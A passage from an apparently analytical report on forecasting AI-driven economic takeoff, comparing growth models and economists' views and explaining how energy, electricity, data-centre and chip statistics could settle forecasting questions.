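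The answers to questions about world totals depend heavily on where growth happens. The model treats the US as a closed economy with fixed trade, and the US generates only about a seventh of the world's electricity. If US generation doubled while every other country carried on as before, world generation would rise by about 15%. American firms could also buy their machine tools from Germany, Japan or China, so the first surge in machinery might appear in another country's statistics. Other rich countries have maximum growth rates similar to that of the US, but they might not all start at the same time.

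The sharpest objection in the discussion of the series came from a commenter who thought advanced chip production might be the real limit, because chipmaking is very complex, has long lead times and would have to expand enormously. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. The commenter still suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after several doublings, even if they weren't one at first. Binder conceded that he hadn't studied the problem in detail and that the model might hide it, since its sectors combine chips with other products. His original reply seems adequate for an economy with plenty of time to expand its chip plants, but weaker for the first few years, which most forecasting questions cover. Growth would also be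 considerably slower if AI needed a thousand times more computing per worker than the series assumes, at least until the computing became cheaper.

Another commenter asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Ordinary consumer demand could absorb the first few doublings. Binder estimates that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, demand would have to come from something else, such as an arms race between states.

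The energy series to watch depends on which fuel powers the growth. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. If countries also limited coal because of its effect on the climate, they would have to run the new factories on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants. Electricity use would then grow faster than total energy use, and at today's costs doubling times would be closer to two years than one.

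### Two other routes to explosive growth

Davidson and Rose Hadshar's essay *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also estimates a doubling time of about a year for fully automated production with present technology, but adds an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, who become much more productive because they always have expert instructions. Davidson and Hadshar think this alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and much later very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. A forecasting question that counted only robots would miss the first stage, because factory output could surge while robot counts were still low. The tenfold figure is much more speculative than the input-output results, since nobody has measured how much better a builder or machinist works under constant expert guidance.

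Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), starts from investment in AI instead of the supply of machines. Spending on chips, data centres and research produces "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Using more of it for training lets AI do more kinds of work, and using more of it to run AI adds digital workers. Their output pays for further investment. The model slows this loop with adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand any kind of capital quickly. A planner with perfect foresight chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption over time.

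In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, but exceeds 30% only once AI can do 50–70% of them. They then added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never find other tasks. With these obstacles, growth at 40% automation was still 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak. If this is right, a visible acceleration should come well before AGI, as the slow-takeoff view predicts.

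There are good reasons to doubt the dates and sizes the model predicts. Its default version predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It also puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, when even a commitment of $500 billion was extraordinary. The model leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology and does not explicitly represent robotics, so it probably puts growth too early. Potlogea and Ho take the gap in investment partly as a sign that the world is investing too little in AI, but it is at least as plausible that investors know about obstacles the model omits.

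The model can't settle the dispute between slow and software-led takeoff either. It allows software to improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% in the same year. Its assumptions rule out a world in which AI improves enormously while output barely changes, so the absence of a software-led takeoff from its simulations is no evidence against one.

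In all of these routes, machines can reproduce the means of production. Trammell and Korinek find that this is the key step across a wide range of growth models. Automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. An AI that could do all research but still depended on human builders and machinists might produce many new designs and only a modest increase in steel output.

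### Why many economists expect much less

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Most economists are near the lower end, including some who expect AI to become very capable. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline. They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags" and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They also note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

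An economy growing at 5% a year doubles in about 14 years. That growth would be remarkable for a rich country, but it is far too slow for even the eight-year doubling in Christiano's test. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) describes a survey in which economists and AI experts predicted even slower growth. Asked to imagine extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they predicted US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

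The main theoretical reason is what the economists Jones and Tonetti call weak links. Production needs many different tasks, and doing one of them almost for free doesn't help much if the others stay slow. In US businesses since 1950, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. But most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving just as fast at the tasks they already did.

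Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs in this example, total output would rise by 19%, spread over a few decades. The result depends heavily on how much the remaining tasks limit output. In a common production formula, making a share a of the inputs unlimited multiplies output by (1 − a)^(1/ρ), where ρ is negative and lower values mean that the remaining tasks limit output more. With a = 0.5, output rises by 19% if ρ is −4, but is multiplied by 2.9 if ρ is −0.65, the default value in *GATE*. (The comparison is rough, because that model applies ρ only to labour tasks and also lets capital accumulate.) Much of the difference between the two camps' predictions comes from the value of ρ, and there is no historical example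 of half the economy's inputs becoming nearly free.

The weak-links evidence fits either forecast, depending on how quickly AI takes over new tasks. If most growth comes from automating more tasks, an AI that automated nearly all of them within a few years should produce a lot of growth. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey notes that nothing about the model is particularly "AI" and that its ingredients would have been familiar ten years ago, and doubts that it will change many optimists' minds. Still, the historical data show that the last unautomated tasks matter more than people tend to assume.

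Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This assumes that people can retrain and move easily, and that only labour limits the remaining task. For example, a licensing office that can issue only a fixed number of permits a year would not issue more if it hired more staff.

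The disagreement is also partly about what to measure. The economists forecast GDP, whereas Binder forecasts physical output and deliberately doesn't convert it into GDP. Physical output can grow without machines replacing babysitters or doctors. GDP growth could stay modest while steel and electricity output multiplied, because people spend most of their money on human services. Epoch AI mentions that real GDP growth could even fall under full automation. Physical data would settle this part of the dispute more clearly than GDP would. The economists have generally not forecast steel or electricity, so a question writer has to infer their forecasts. For example, GDP growth of 4–5% a year, with weak links in construction, permits and power supply, would be hard to reconcile with electricity output doubling in five years.

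### Why early physical growth can point to a slow takeoff

Cotra explains why a surge in factories and power plants may be evidence against a fast takeoff. A slow takeoff depends on chip plants, robots and power supply, so physical changes appear before AI can do all the work of scientists. In a fast, software-led takeoff, they appear only afterwards.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three views a one-third chance. The forecaster also thinks the chance that world machinery output will grow at twice its usual rate for two years before AGI is 60% under slow takeoff, 20% under software-led takeoff and 10% under no takeoff. If this growth happens, the probability of slow takeoff rises to 67%, and software-led takeoff falls to 22%. If AGI arrives without it, slow takeoff falls to 19%, software-led takeoff rises to 38% and no takeoff to 43%. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern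 doesn't depend on their exact values. Early growth is good evidence for slow takeoff. Its absence does little to distinguish software-led takeoff from no takeoff, even though those two views are the furthest apart.

This inference has weak points. Companies might build factories because they expect AGI soon, in which case the boom would come first even if software then took off on its own. A war or a large public investment programme could produce the same surge, and an ordinary upswing can look like an acceleration until it is tested statistically. Chips and data centres are poor evidence on this point because, under both takeoff views, they grow rapidly before AGI. An investment boom in them could also happen without a takeoff, since earlier technologies attracted heavy investment too. Machinery, metals, robots and electricity used outside data centres are more informative.

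A surge in machinery after AGI would be evidence against the no-takeoff view, but only its size and timing could distinguish the other two views. If the new AI can only use present techniques, the electricity supply would take four or five years to double, and a software-led takeoff would look almost the same in physical data as a slow takeoff that started later. Only much faster growth, such as electricity doubling within a year of AGI, would clearly show that AI had invented far better ways of producing things. Cotra describes fast-takeoff believers who expect centuries' worth of new technology within months, weeks or even days of AGI. If no surge came within three years of a well-defined AGI milestone, that would be strong evidence against their view, provided that nobody had deliberately held construction back.

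The table combines these predictions. "Full automation" means AGI plus robots that can do physical work. The figures for the years after full automation come mainly from Binder's model. The entries for the period before AGI are inferences from the three views, made without a model.

| Indicator | No takeoff | Slow takeoff | Software-led fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and data centres | May boom for some years, then slow as the market matures | Rapid growth for years before AGI and afterwards | Rapid growth before AGI, little extra during the months of software progress, then a surge |
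| Machinery and primary metals | Growth stays in its historical range | Growth rises before AGI, and output doubles within about a year of full automation | No early sign, then a doubling within months once construction starts |
| Prices of machinery and construction | Ordinary cycles | Rise before AGI as investors compete for supplies | Rise suddenly after AGI |
| Robots | Steady growth in particular uses | Rapid growth before AGI, tens of millions about four years after full automation | Few before AGI, then the same path or a much faster one |
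| Electricity generation | Growth of a few per cent a year | Some acceleration before AGI, first doubling about 4–5 years after full automation, second about 2 years later | No early sign outside data centres, then a first doubling in 4–5 years with present techniques or within months with new ones |
| World output | Growth near its present rate, perhaps a few points higher | Clear acceleration before AGI, then growth above 20% a year | Little change before AGI, then a late and possibly abrupt jump |

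## Energy and electricity

Factories, robots and data centres all run on energy, so an industrial explosion would eventually appear in energy statistics. But questions about "energy" can refer to any of four quantities. World primary energy, usually measured in exajoules (EJ), is the energy people capture from fuels, sunlight, wind and other sources, before conversion losses. World electricity generation is what all power plants produce in a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). One exajoule is 278 TWh. Generating capacity is the most power that plants can produce at once, in gigawatts (GW). Data-centre electricity use is a small part of total consumption, but it is the only one of the four that directly concerns AI.

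The main international sources of energy data are the Energy Institute, a professional body for people who work in energy, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. Most of the figures below come from the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* and the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*.

| Series | Latest level | Usual growth | Strong recent years | First annual figure |
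|---|---|---|---|---|
| World primary energy | just over 600 EJ (2025) | 1.3% a year | 2.5% in 2018, 5.1% in 2021 | April |
| World electricity generation | about 32,000 TWh (2025) | 2.6–2.8% a year | 4.4% in 2024, about 6% in 2021 | February to April |
| US electricity generation | 4,304 TWh (2024) | under 0.7% a year | 2.8% in 2024 | early the next year |
| China's electricity use | over 9,500 TWh (2025) | 5–7% a year | 7.0% in 2024 | early the next year |
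| Data-centre electricity use | 485 TWh (2025) | about 12% a year | 17% in 2025 | April |

World electricity generation is the best of these series for telling whether a takeoff is happening, since automated factories would need electricity whatever they made. Faster growth in electricity use outside data centres before AGI would also point to a slow takeoff. Primary energy is a weaker indicator of both, mainly because of how statisticians count it. Data-centre electricity use measures the expansion of AI but, like chip production, is weak evidence about takeoff speed.

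### Capacity as an early sign

Companies build power plants before they run them, so capacity is the most useful of the four quantities for spotting a slow takeoff early. Equipment orders rise even earlier. Gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Large gas plants take about four years to plan, finance and build, and the average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. A surge in capacity within months of AGI would instead point to a software-led takeoff with new building techniques.

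The amount of electricity a gigawatt of capacity generates depends on the technology. The world had 1,865 GW of solar capacity and 1,135 GW of wind at the end of 2024. Solar plants generated around 2,100 TWh that year, about 13% of what the year-end capacity would have produced at full power around the clock. Nuclear plants typically generate over 80% of their maximum. Some statistics also count batteries as capacity, although they only store electricity. Companies added almost 110 GW of batteries in 2025, along with a record 800 GW of renewables, three-quarters of it solar. A boom in cheap panels and batteries could therefore raise total capacity by half with a much smaller rise in generation. A question about capacity has to list which technologies count.

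### Choosing a primary energy series

The largest one-year rise in primary energy between 2014 and 2024 came in 2021, when it went from 536 to 563 EJ, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2025). Nearly all of this rise was recovery from the pandemic, since the total was already 559 EJ in 2019. Measured against the previous peak, growth in 2021 was only 0.8%. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives average growth of 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, which is faster than in the past decade.

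The two main publishers disagree about both the level and the growth of global energy demand. For 2025, the Energy Institute reports just over 600 EJ and growth of 1.7%, while the IEA reports 655 EJ, as quoted in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026), and growth of 1.3%. For China, the Energy Institute reports growth of 2.4%, according to BOFIT's *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026), while the IEA reports 1.7%. The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, including modern renewables that generate electricity. The IEA also counts fuels such as firewood that people gather for themselves, which probably explains most of the difference in level. If a question uses the IEA as a substitute source, both years of any comparison should come from the IEA, because dividing an IEA figure by an Energy Institute one would overstate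 growth by about 9 percentage points.

Even within one publication, the answer can depend on which number someone looks up. The Energy Institute's 2025 Statistical Review of World Energy prints growth of 1.78% for 2024, but its annual totals of 580.28 and 592.22 EJ imply 2.06%. The printed rate is lower because it is adjusted for the extra day in a leap year. A question about whether growth exceeded 2% would have had two defensible answers. It is safer to ask about the ratio of the two annual totals.

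The IEA published its first full figures for 2025 in April 2026, and the Energy Institute published its own on 30 June. Both sets of figures can change later. The Energy Institute revises past years in each edition, according to its *About us* page. For example, it put 2024 growth in oil use at 0.7% in its 2025 edition and at 1.1% in the next. As with GWP, revisions of this size matter only when a question's threshold is close to ordinary growth.

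### How the accounting rule moves the total

A much larger change came from how the Energy Institute converts electricity into primary energy. Coal plants turn only about a third of the energy in coal into electricity and lose the rest as heat, so 100 TWh of electricity from coal counts as about 300 TWh of primary energy. Solar panels and wind turbines burn no fuel, so statisticians have to decide what to count as their primary energy. *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) compares the two main rules.

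The Energy Institute used the substitution method until 2025. This method counts solar, wind, hydro and nuclear electricity as the fossil fuel energy needed to generate the same amount of electricity. At a typical plant efficiency of 40%, 100 TWh of solar counts as 250 TWh. Under the physical energy content method, which replaced it, 100 TWh of solar, wind or hydro counts as 100 TWh, while nuclear electricity counts as the heat from the reactor. The Energy Institute's *Methodology* (2025) assumes that reactors are 33% efficient, so 100 TWh of nuclear electricity counts as about 300 TWh.

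The choice between the two rules makes a large difference for 2024. Hydro supplied 16 EJ of electricity that year, and wind and solar together supplied 15% of world generation, or about 16.7 EJ. Nuclear reactors produced 30.7 EJ of heat, which corresponds to about 10.1 EJ of electricity.

| Source | Physical content (EJ) | Substitution at 40% (EJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Hydro | 16 | 40 |
| Wind and solar | 17 | 42 |
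| Nuclear | 31 | 25 |
| Everything else | 529 | 529 |
| Total | 592 | 636 |

(For simplicity, this leaves electricity from biomass and geothermal plants unchanged.) The old rule gives a total 44 EJ, or about 7%, higher for the same amount of fuel and electricity. That difference is more than five years of growth at the recent average rate.

The rule matters even more for predictions about a takeoff. World electricity generation in 2025 was about 115 EJ. If it doubled, with all the new electricity coming from solar panels, primary energy would rise by about 19% under the present rule and 44% under the old one. If the new electricity came from coal, the rise would be more than 50% under either rule. Someone could correctly predict an enormous industrial expansion and still get a question about primary energy wrong because the expansion ran on solar power. Primary energy could even fall. Replacing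 all of 2024's coal-fired electricity with solar would have reduced the total by about 13% without reducing the supply of electricity.

The change of rule also shows why a question needs more than one fallback. In 2025, the Energy Institute promised to keep the old series online, but by August 2026, according to Ritchie and Rosado, it no longer published it. The new rule applies to the whole history, so it creates no false jump within one edition, but comparing a new figure with one from an old edition would create one. The criteria should name the accounting method and take both figures from the same edition.

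### Electricity is easier to count

A terawatt-hour of electricity is the same whether it comes from coal or sunlight, so questions about electricity avoid the conversion problem. The question writer still has to specify where in the system to measure it. The Energy Institute's figures imply that the world generated about 31,000 TWh in 2024 and about 3% more in 2025. But the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh. Power plants use some electricity themselves, and grids lose some on the way to customers. The Energy Institute reports gross generation, before subtracting what the plants use, while the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) emphasises net generation. Each measure is a reasonable basis for a question, as long as the question uses only one.

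The IEA publishes quick world estimates in an annual electricity report in February, a broader review in April and a mid-year update. The think tank Ember publishes a review of world electricity each spring and updates its data during the year. Ember has been a partner in the Energy Institute's review since 2026, so those two sources are not fully independent, and the IEA is a better check on either.

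The EIA publishes monthly US generation figures with a delay of a few months, and its headline total leaves out small rooftop solar installations. China's National Bureau of Statistics also publishes monthly generation figures, but they cover only larger industrial companies and miss much of the country's rooftop solar. The bureau's annual communiqué, usually published at the end of February, has broader coverage, so a question that compared the sum of China's monthly figures with the communiqué's annual total would mix two different sets of producers.

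China uses about a third of the world's electricity and accounted for 58% of the growth in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. If China's growth slowed from 5% to 2%, world growth would fall by about one percentage point, enough to hide a considerable acceleration in the US. China also nearly doubled its electricity supply in the decade to 2024 through ordinary industrial development. A doubling within ten years is therefore weak evidence of a takeoff in a developing country, but much stronger evidence in the US, where demand had been almost flat.

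### Data centres

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and that use by AI-focused centres grew by 50%. It projects total use of 950 TWh in 2030, or growth of about 14% a year. This is slower than in 2025 because the IEA expects shortages of grid connections, memory chips and electrical equipment to limit construction.

These figures come from a model because nobody meters data centres as a group. The US has no complete national inventory of them, and many utilities only recently began to track them as a separate kind of customer, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Analysts estimate how many servers are running and multiply by the power each one draws, with an allowance for cooling and idle time. Forecast shipments of AI servers are a key input to the IEA's projections, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre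 demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. The IEA also tracks the construction of large AI sites by satellite.

Estimates of electricity use depend heavily on the allowance for idle time. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the US power research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, estimated that American AI data centres had 5 GW of power capacity in August 2025 and could pass 50 GW by 2030. Over a year, 5 GW of capacity would use 44 TWh at full power but only 26 TWh at 60% of it. The capacity estimate is fairly robust, since calculations from chip deliveries, company spending and known data centres gave broadly similar results, but none of these methods measures how heavily the machines are used.

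The IEA describes growth in data-centre electricity use in 2025 as in line with its earlier projection, and its forecast for 2030 has barely moved from the 945 TWh it published a year before. This agreement is limited evidence that the projection is accurate, because the estimate for 2025 also comes from the IEA, and a mistaken assumption about servers could affect both. The answer to a forecasting question about data-centre electricity use in 2030 will therefore depend partly on the IEA's model. The question should name the publication that will settle it and state what happens if the IEA changes its definition of a data centre.

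Doubling data centres' electricity use would add 485 TWh, or only 1.7% of world consumption. World consumption rose by around 800 TWh in 2025, a rate that adds 485 TWh in about seven months. Data centres accounted for only 70 TWh of that rise. To raise world consumption by half on their own, they would have to use about 30 times as much electricity as they do now, which would take 22 years at 17% annual growth, or more than eight years at 50%. Nachtrieb and Smith extrapolate 15% annual growth and find that AI would use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. They count all data-centre use as AI use, and constant exponential growth over 25 years is a very strong assumption. Even in their projection, data centres would use only a small share of the world's electricity in the early 2030s.

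In the US, the effect is already visible. Data centres accounted for about half of the 2% growth in electricity demand in 2025.

### What breaks the link with output

Energy is a good indicator of production only if the two grow together. Over the past 75 years, the world economy has grown 14-fold and energy demand six-fold, according to the Energy Institute, so each doubling of output came with an average rise of about 60% in energy use. An industrial explosion would probably need more energy per unit of output, since metals and machinery would make up so much of it. Growth in software and services would need less. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to economic growth would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, partly because the extra output would be mostly in services that use little energy. This estimate assumes that AI raises productivity task by task in an economy much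 like today's, which is close to the no-takeoff view, so it is weak evidence against the other views.

For AI itself, the link is looser still. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, write electricity use as

E = S × γ

where S is the amount of computing and γ is the energy each computation takes. If computing triples in a year and hardware becomes 1.3 times as efficient, which is about the historical rate, electricity use rises 2.3-fold. Better algorithms weaken the link further, because they get more useful work out of each computation. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But users have moved to video, reasoning and long agent tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Knowing how much electricity AI uses therefore tells a forecaster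 little about how much work it does.

Kim and colleagues added AI to a model of the US energy system. With no efficiency gains, AI used about 420 TWh a year by 2030 and 830 TWh by 2050, roughly a tenth of American electricity. When efficiency doubled every 2.3 years until 2035, its electricity use fell to levels the researchers call implausibly low. Since that rate is only slightly faster than the historical one, the model probably understates how much more computing people would buy as it became cheaper.

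Figures on utility sales would miss electricity that data centres generate on site. Developers who can't get a grid connection are installing their own gas generators, and the IEA expects 15–27 GW of them by 2030, mostly in the US. Operators need 30–70% more generating capacity than they use, to allow for breakdowns and swings in demand. On those figures, the generators might produce 80–180 TWh a year, or about 2–4% of current US generation. The EIA's total for all sectors should capture most of this, although the agency's surveys could miss plants with no grid connection.

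Changes in fuel prices can move primary energy and electricity in different directions. When US gas prices rose by 50% in 2025, power companies switched to coal, and US coal use grew by 10%. Coal plants need more fuel than gas plants to make the same amount of electricity, so the switch alone raised primary energy use. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* lists the switch among the reasons US energy demand grew by more than 2%. The shock of 2026, when war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, was larger, but the IEA's mid-year update still forecast that world electricity demand would grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

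Shocks can also end a long trend. Electricity demand in the American Pacific Northwest had grown by 7% a year for two decades, and planners in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed that this growth would continue. The Washington Public Power Supply System started building five nuclear plants to meet the expected demand. Then energy prices jumped in the mid-1970s, demand grew far more slowly than forecast, and the utility finished only one plant. In 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds.

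Weather affects electricity use most in single countries and single years. India's electricity use had grown by more than 6% a year for four years, but an early monsoon cut growth to 1.4% in 2025. In Southeast Asia, milder weather helped reduce growth from 8.6% to 3%. These effects partly cancel out worldwide, since a cold winter in one region can offset a cool summer in another.

The hardest case for a question writer is a grid that can't supply what customers want, because generation might then grow slowly even while demand for AI and new factories is exploding. Lists of customers waiting for a connection are a poor measure of unmet demand, since developers apply in several places and later withdraw. When the utility AEP Ohio tightened its requirements in 2025, its queue of data-centre projects shrank from 30 GW to 13 GW. Binding commitments, such as turbine orders with deposits, would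 be better evidence. If generation grows slowly while such orders and electricity prices rise sharply, a "no" on a generation question is better evidence of long construction times than of a slow AI takeoff.

### One year or ten

Good Judgment Open's *How much net electricity will the US generate in 2026* is a good example of a one-year question. It specifies the EIA table and row that settle it, and gives the 2024 figure of 4,304 TWh as a starting point. Its nine answer ranges cover every possible outcome. In March 2026, the forecasts were as follows:

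| US net generation in 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 4,350 TWh | 1.1% |
| 4,350–4,450 TWh | 16.9% |
| 4,450–4,550 TWh | 56.0% |
| 4,550–4,650 TWh | 22.7% |
| 4,650–4,750 TWh | 3.2% |
| 4,750 TWh or more | 0.1% |

If generation grew by 2% in 2025, as demand did, it reached about 4,390 TWh. Using the midpoint of each range, the forecasters' expected value for 2026 was about 4,510 TWh, or growth of 2.7%. That growth is fast by recent American standards but has almost nothing to do with takeoff. Each range is 100 TWh wide, and data centres added only around 43 TWh to US demand in 2025. Doubling that contribution would raise the total by less than half the width of a range, and a hot summer or cold winter could do the same. Even the highest range, 4,950 TWh or more, starts only about 13% above the 2025 level.

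The question closes on 31 December 2026, before the EIA has published data for the whole year, and does not specify which later release will settle it. If the first total were 4,449 TWh and a revision raised it to 4,451, the answer would depend on which release was used. Specifying the first release that covers all 12 months would fix this.

National electricity generation is still the best energy series for a one-year question. The data come out quickly, forecasters get regular feedback, and repeated questions show who understands the ordinary trend. World totals are less suitable over one year. pv magazine's *Global electricity demand to rise in 2026 as renewables lead, says IEA* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the IEA expected world electricity demand to grow by 3.3% that year. The outcome was about 3%. Although half the year was already over when the IEA made its forecast, the error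 was roughly 80 TWh, slightly more than that year's growth in data-centre use.

Over ten years, world electricity generation is the better choice. The effects of weather and fuel prices mostly average out, power companies have time to build plants and lines, and it does not matter which country the factories are in. Ten years of growth at 2.8% would raise generation by 32%, and growth at the 3.8% the IEA forecasts for 2027 would raise it by 45%. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the IEA expects world electricity use to take until 2050 to nearly double. Doubling within ten years would take growth of 7.2% a year, so a threshold of twice the previous peak is well above normal growth. If full automation came in the first half of the decade, generation could pass this threshold in time, since a first doubling takes four to five years in Binder's model. If it came in the eighth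 year, the answer would probably be "no" even with a takeoff under way, which is a reason to ask the same question with several deadlines.

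## Chips and data centres

Chip and data-centre indicators should move earlier than most other physical indicators, but several years of rapid growth in them would fit all three views of takeoff and the theory that AI is an investment bubble. These four positions differ on how long the growth will last and whether companies will learn to build new plants much faster.

### The production chain and its delays

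AI accelerators are chips specialised for the arithmetic inside AI models. Making them starts with lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines. Fabrication plants, or fabs, use lithography machines to build circuits on each wafer over many hundreds of steps. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and packaging plants join the processor and memory together. Server makers then assemble the accelerators into racks for data centres.

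| Step | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Ordering and receiving an advanced lithography machine | 1–2 years |
| Building a fab, from breaking ground to volume production | 2–4 years |
| Processing an advanced wafer | 3–5 months |
| Making and stacking high-bandwidth memory | about 6 months, at the same time as the wafers |
| Packaging and testing | 1–2 months |
| From the sale of an accelerator to its first use | 3–4 months |
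| Building a large data centre | 1–3.6 years |

The range for data centres comes from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The delay between sale and use is an assumption in Epoch AI's estimates, and the delays for earlier steps are rough industry norms. Delays vary most for fabs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, took about three and a half years to bring its first Arizona plant into volume production, but well under three years for a less advanced one in Kumamoto, Japan.

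An order placed today can become working computing power in roughly 10 to 12 months if existing plants and data centres have room, but it takes three to five years if it needs a new fab. Most of the chips that come into use in the first half-year after AGI will therefore be made from wafers that fabs started before AGI. A question about computing capacity that closes within a year of AGI would mainly measure earlier investment plans, regardless of the AI's capabilities.

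### The available series

Several organisations publish figures on parts of this chain. TSMC reports its revenue, which EconoTimes covers in *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026). World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) collects sales figures from chipmakers, and the industry association SEMI covers silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment. Customs offices record trade in chips, and OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) adds up these records across about 200 countries. Epoch AI estimates chip sales and data-centre capacity, mostly in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

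| Series | Unit | A recent figure | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC revenue | Taiwan dollars | NT$587 billion in October 2026, up 59.7% in a year | monthly, around the 10th |
| WSTS chip sales | US dollars | $792 billion in 2025, up 26% | monthly, about five weeks after the month ends |
| SEMI wafer shipments | square inches | 12.3 billion in 2024, down 3% | quarterly, about one month after the quarter ends |
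| SEMI equipment sales | US dollars | $117 billion in 2024, up 10% | quarterly, about two months after the quarter ends |
| Customs records (OEC) | US dollars | $304 billion of processor imports in 2023 | annual, two years or more after the year ends |
| Epoch AI chip sales | H100-equivalents | sales growing 2.5-fold a year | irregular, most recently 24 November 2026 |
| Epoch AI data centres | megawatts and H100-equivalents | sites with about 46% of world AI computing | irregular, most recently 23 November 2026 |

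TSMC's revenue is the fastest of these, but a single month can mislead. Revenue grew 59.7% year on year in October 2026, compared with 43.3% over the first ten months of the year. *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, attributes the October jump partly to Apple stocking up on chips for new iPhones. The dollar figure also depends on the exchange rate. October's sales come to $17.8 billion at the rate EconoTimes used and $18.5 billion at the rate in TSMC's own forecast for the quarter.

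The WSTS total includes every kind of chip and can swing widely with memory prices. SEMI's wafer data avoid the price problem, but they are a poor measure of the AI boom because AI accelerators take up only a small part of the world's silicon area. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from AI computing rose 2.6-fold, to $102 billion, according to Epoch AI. Over almost the same period, world wafer shipments fell by 3% and were still a sixth below their 2022 peak. Wafer shipments would be a better measure of an industrial explosion, since new machines, vehicles and robots all need ordinary chips. The equipment sales that SEMI reports should rise earlier than wafer shipments, because fabs buy machines before they use them to make chips, although government subsidies for domestic chipmaking also raise them.

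Customs codes are too broad to pick out AI chips. The code OEC uses covers all kinds of processors and controllers. A chip may also cross several borders on its way into a server, so adding up imports can count it more than once. Official records miss smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates from indictments and news reports. The Federal Reserve (2026) has compiled a monthly series of world AI-related imports, which is more useful than annual totals for spotting a turning point. Customs data are best for showing where chips go. Epoch AI uses them in *AI chips* to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China.

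Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database is the closest match to what most forecasters want to know. It covers the largest designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running yet. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. The Nvidia estimates divide reported revenue by estimated prices, and figures from Nvidia's chief executive allow a partial check. For chips sold outside China up to October 2025, the method gave 4.3 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 2.5 million of the next generation, Blackwell, while the chief executive's figures were 4 million and 3 million. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the estimate is about 7% below his total. That is fairly reassuring for Nvidia, although Epoch AI had already taken his figures into account when it set its Hopper prices.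 There is much less evidence about Amazon's chips.

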